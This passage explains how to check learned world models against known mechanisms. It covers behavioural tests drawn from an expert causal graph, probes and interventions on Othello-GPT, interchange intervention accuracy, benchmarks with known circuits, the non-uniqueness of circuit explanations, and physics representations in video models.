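The second advantage matters most when the data are misleading, like the tank's settled log, which fits several wrong rules for the temperature. An engineer who knows how the controller works would immediately ask what happens when the valve is fixed, and the answer to that one question is enough to distinguish the correct rule from the wrong ones.

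An expert graph can supply many of these questions. In the tank, a tester can take each of the twelve possible arrows, set the supposed cause to two different values, hold the other two variables fixed and ask the model to predict the supposed effect at the next step. The prediction should change for the four real arrows and stay the same for the other eight. The 23 subsystems of the cryoplant give 506 such questions. The tester also needs equations, a simulator or an experiment on the plant to check the direction and size of a predicted change.

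A model that answers all 506 questions correctly may still be wrong about combinations of disturbances. If each of the 23 subsystems can be either disturbed or left alone, there are about 8.4 million combinations, even ignoring the size of each disturbance. Random sampling helps somewhat, because if a model passes all of 300 randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of tests drawn in the same way.

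That figure doesn't apply to the actions an AI system chooses for itself. The system searches for the plan with the best predicted result, so it can choose a plan because the model overestimates how well it will turn out. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in a thousand, and the system compares 10,000 plans. About ten of those plans will have wrong predictions, and if one of them looks better than every correctly predicted plan, the system will choose it. The tester should also check the plans that the system prefers, ideally before anyone carries them out.

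## Can a network's internals be checked against a known mechanism?

Behavioural tests leave many situations untried, so it would help to know how a network arrives at its predictions. A network trained on the tank might compute the heat supplied by the steam and add it to the effect of the inflow, just as the two effects add in the tank. That would be a better reason to trust it in new situations than a long list of correct answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm inside a trained network.

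### Decoding a quantity and showing that the network uses it

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations, the values its internal units take for a given input. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the quantity, but the network may not use that information. The tank network described earlier, for example, computed the heat from the steam and then did not use it. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

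*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only the list of squares played, never the board or the rules. In new games, its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

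The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a negative control. Its activations retain enough information about the moves for a probe to get about three quarters of the squares right, so the linear probes' 80% on the trained network is unimpressive. The nonlinear probes did far better, but they are small neural networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might compute the board from the moves, even if Othello-GPT doesn't. The control makes this less likely, since the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network.

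The intervention is better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. They repeated the edit in five successive layers, because later layers partly undid it. They then compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted the wrong and missing moves. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for impossible boards, so it almost certainly uses something like a board to choose its moves.

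The network also represents the board more simply than the first probes suggested. Those probes classified discs as black or white, but according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Nanda and colleagues found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. A disc's color is an exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't compute. When discs were labeled by owner instead, linear probes worked, and linear edits to the representation changed the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the network.

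However, some of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with summaries of the move list that leave out which discs changed colour. The most detailed summary records whether anyone has played on a square, who did and how long ago. Only accuracy beyond that baseline is evidence that the network tracks the changes. By this standard, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

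A network can also play inconsistently even when researchers can decode the board from it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) note in *From States to Dynamics* that Vafa and colleagues found the same weaknesses in Othello-GPT trained on championship games as in their street-map networks. Othello-GPT may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, and forcing legal moves on it for a small share of turns makes most of its games invalid. Yet the nonlinear probe correctly recovered more than 90% of the squares from a network with the same kind of training.

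Cao and colleagues looked for signs of broken rules in the version trained on random games. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell apart three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and moving out of turn. A second detector, which needed no labels, measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. Its AUROC was about 0.68, or 0.75 after the researchers translated the activations into a larger set of features. They haven't yet tested whether pushing the activations in these directions makes the network play illegally, so the evidence comes only from decoding.

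Other networks besides Othello-GPT also seem to learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of Othello variants with different starting boards and different rules for legal moves and for changing discs, so researchers can study how one network handles several games with known rules.

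### Swapping one internal state

An edit guided by a probe may create activations that never occur in normal use. An interchange intervention avoids inventing values by copying a state from one run of the network into another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, illustrate it with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the ones digits, works out whether to carry a one, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The test goes as follows:

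1. Run the model on 17 + 25. It answers 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and save the internal state that supposedly holds the carry.
3. Run 17 + 25 again, but replace that state with the saved one.
4. Make the same swap in the hypothesised causal model. The carry becomes 0, so the tens digit is 1 + 2 = 3, the ones digit stays 2, and the answer is 32.
5. Compare the two answers. If the language model also answers 32, the hypothesis has passed one test.

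Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two answers match. Take four sums: 17 + 25 and 38 + 16, which need a carry, and 30 + 47 and 21 + 14, which don't. Each can receive the state of any other, which makes 12 ordered pairs. Three imaginary networks that all add correctly would score very differently:

| What the copied state does | Answer to 17 + 25 with the state from 30 + 47 | Matches | Accuracy |
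|---|---|---|---|
| It holds only the carry | 32 | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| The network ignores it | 42 | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| It holds the whole sum of the ones digits | 37 | 0 of 12 | 0% |

The second network matches in four pairs only because both sums have the same carry, so the swap should change nothing. Its 33% is the score for a state that has no effect, so it is the baseline for the other networks. The third network uses the state and carries, but copying the state also replaces the ones digit. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher chose a state that holds more than the carry.

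Networks rarely store a quantity in a single unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the activations that makes swapping a few of the new coordinates pass the test as often as possible. Researchers then measure the accuracy on new input pairs. *MIB* used DAS to look for the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice science questions, and reported an accuracy of 84% at the best layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For the carry, the accuracy was only 65%, although the model gets 96% of the additions right. The model may not carry the way people do, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

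### Networks with a built-in algorithm

The nearest equivalent of an expert-built graph is a network whose algorithm was put there by researchers. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is an exact answer key, unlike the cryoplant's graph. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research, which lacks such a key, to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights. The model reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced computed the same function as the original.

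Compiled networks differ greatly from ordinary ones, though. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that no two of its features share the same units. A method that works on compiled networks may therefore fail on a network trained on data.

*InterpBench* offers 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known algorithm. During training, the researchers swapped corresponding states in the algorithm and the network, and penalised any difference in the results. Components that should play no part could still influence the answer, so the researchers also swapped the states of those components and penalised any change in the output. They trained the main networks until the networks passed every test of both kinds on the validation data.

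The weights of the resulting networks are distributed much more like those of ordinary networks than the weights of compiled networks are. When researchers removed the components that a discovery method had rejected, the changes in accuracy were also closer to those in ordinary networks. But each network performs only one task, so it has too few features for them to share units. The training also forced a clean separation between the parts that matter and the rest, which nothing in ordinary training requires. A method that fails on these networks is probably poor, but success is weaker evidence that a method would work on a large language model.

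Researchers use such networks to test methods for finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that performs a task. Gupta and colleagues compared five of these methods and found that ACDC clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier tests on ordinary networks had not shown clearly which of the two was better.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network to complete sentences in which Mary and John go out and John gives something to Mary. They knew its circuit, so they could score each method's ranking of the connections by AUROC. For ordinary networks they had to measure how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full network $N$:

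$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how much higher the network scores one answer than another, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component disabled. If the difference is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything disabled, then $f=0.75$. The benchmark averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so an average of 0 is best.

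| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 on the same kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching (a fast approximation) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching swaps the state of one connection at a time and measures the effect. It did best on GPT-2, an early language model, but ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. The researchers suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and that changing connections one by one can miss their joint effects. The two results come from different networks, so they don't prove that the circuits that scored well on GPT-2 are wrong. But reproducing an ordinary network's behaviour is a different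 test from matching a known circuit.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried popular neuroscience methods on a classic microprocessor with a design that engineers understand completely. In one experiment, they disabled the chip's transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Some transistors were essential only for Donkey Kong. They perform simple operations that this game happens to use, but a neuroscientist could mistake them for dedicated "Donkey Kong" transistors. The methods revealed plenty of structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. More data would not have helped much, since the researchers could already record and change whatever they liked.

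### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is.

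The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for units that matched the intermediate steps, and found 159 matches with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for both algorithms.

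Larger networks made the ambiguity worse. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

These are toy networks, and a large model that has to use its units efficiently might allow fewer alternatives. Three papers looked at language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that had different components but worked interchangeably, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, the alternatives may be versions of one mechanism. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of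 neurons in three model families, and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour. An engineer who wants to know what a network will predict when someone overrides the valve could use any explanation that gets this right. But if she wants to remove a faulty rule from the network, she needs to know where it is, and with 85 circuits she has 85 places to look. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

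### Mappings that fit too well

The flexibility of the mapping between network and algorithm causes a further problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. Besides solving the task, the network has to meet four conditions:

- Its possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
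- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- Its layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof relies on the fact that, if no information is lost, the original inputs can still be identified from the swapped states. A sufficiently complicated mapping can use this to compute the answer the algorithm would give, and then select an internal state that makes the network produce it. Because the mapping computes the answer, the network only has to be capable of producing every answer.

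In practice, too, a flexible nonlinear mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John when applied to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Rotations were much less prone to such false matches, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training.

Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, and compare it to extreme overfitting. When they tested a mapping on names not seen in training, its accuracy was low. One safeguard is to test mappings on new kinds of input. Another is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted mappings as part of the claim, and notes that nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared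 Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods scored substantially higher at locating causal variables in a competition based on *MIB*. The theorem makes it hard to tell how much of that improvement is real.

Linear mappings aren't safe either. Imagine a network that recalls the answer to every sum from memory. It stores the answer as $n$ and also keeps a record $c$ of whether there was a carry, which it never uses. A researcher describes its state with two new coordinates,

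$$a=c,\qquad b=n-10c,$$

so that $n=b+10a$. For 17 + 25, $a=1$ and $b=32$. Copying $a=0$ from 30 + 47 gives $n=32$, exactly what the carrying algorithm predicts. The same works for every pair, so the interchange accuracy is 100%, although the network never carries. Changing $a$ while holding $b$ fixed secretly changes the stored answer.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of false match in real models. The researchers first tested the plainly wrong hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation still produced strong effects in the predicted direction. The same kind of mapping also found a "carry" in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions involved to check whether the model depends on it. Accuracy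 on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

This deletion test is useful but not conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a false match. In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention is misleading if it relies on directions that normally have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues object instead to linking two directions that have no causal connection in the model. They admit that "no causal connection" is hard to define precisely inside a network.

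### Looking for physics in video models

In video models, the known mechanism is physics. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) compares their internals with a physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move. An engine would store the direction of motion in a few numbers and use them for every task. Synthetic videos of balls with known velocity and acceleration made it possible to check what the models represented. The models spread the direction of motion over tens of dimensions, and steering it required changing dozens of them. These dimensions also had almost nothing in common with those for judging whether an event was physically plausible. A model can therefore contain the right information without organising it as an engineer would, and a search for one internal variable per physical quantity may miss it.

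Other work in 2026 changes such representations instead of only reading them. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) intervenes on the internal physics representations of a pretrained video model. *Compact but Moving* (2026) studies world models that update an internal state step by step, and examines whether an edit stays effective as the model keeps predicting. An edited model may respond correctly at the next step and then drift back to its original forecast.

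The questions drawn from the tank's graph for behavioural tests also work for such edits. Suppose a researcher edits a world model's internal representation of temperature to raise it by 4 degrees while the controller is on. The model should then predict that quality falls, the valve starts to close and inflow stays the same. If predicted quality falls but the predicted valve position doesn't change, then probably either the model represents T→Q but not T→V, or the edit reached only part of its representation of temperature.
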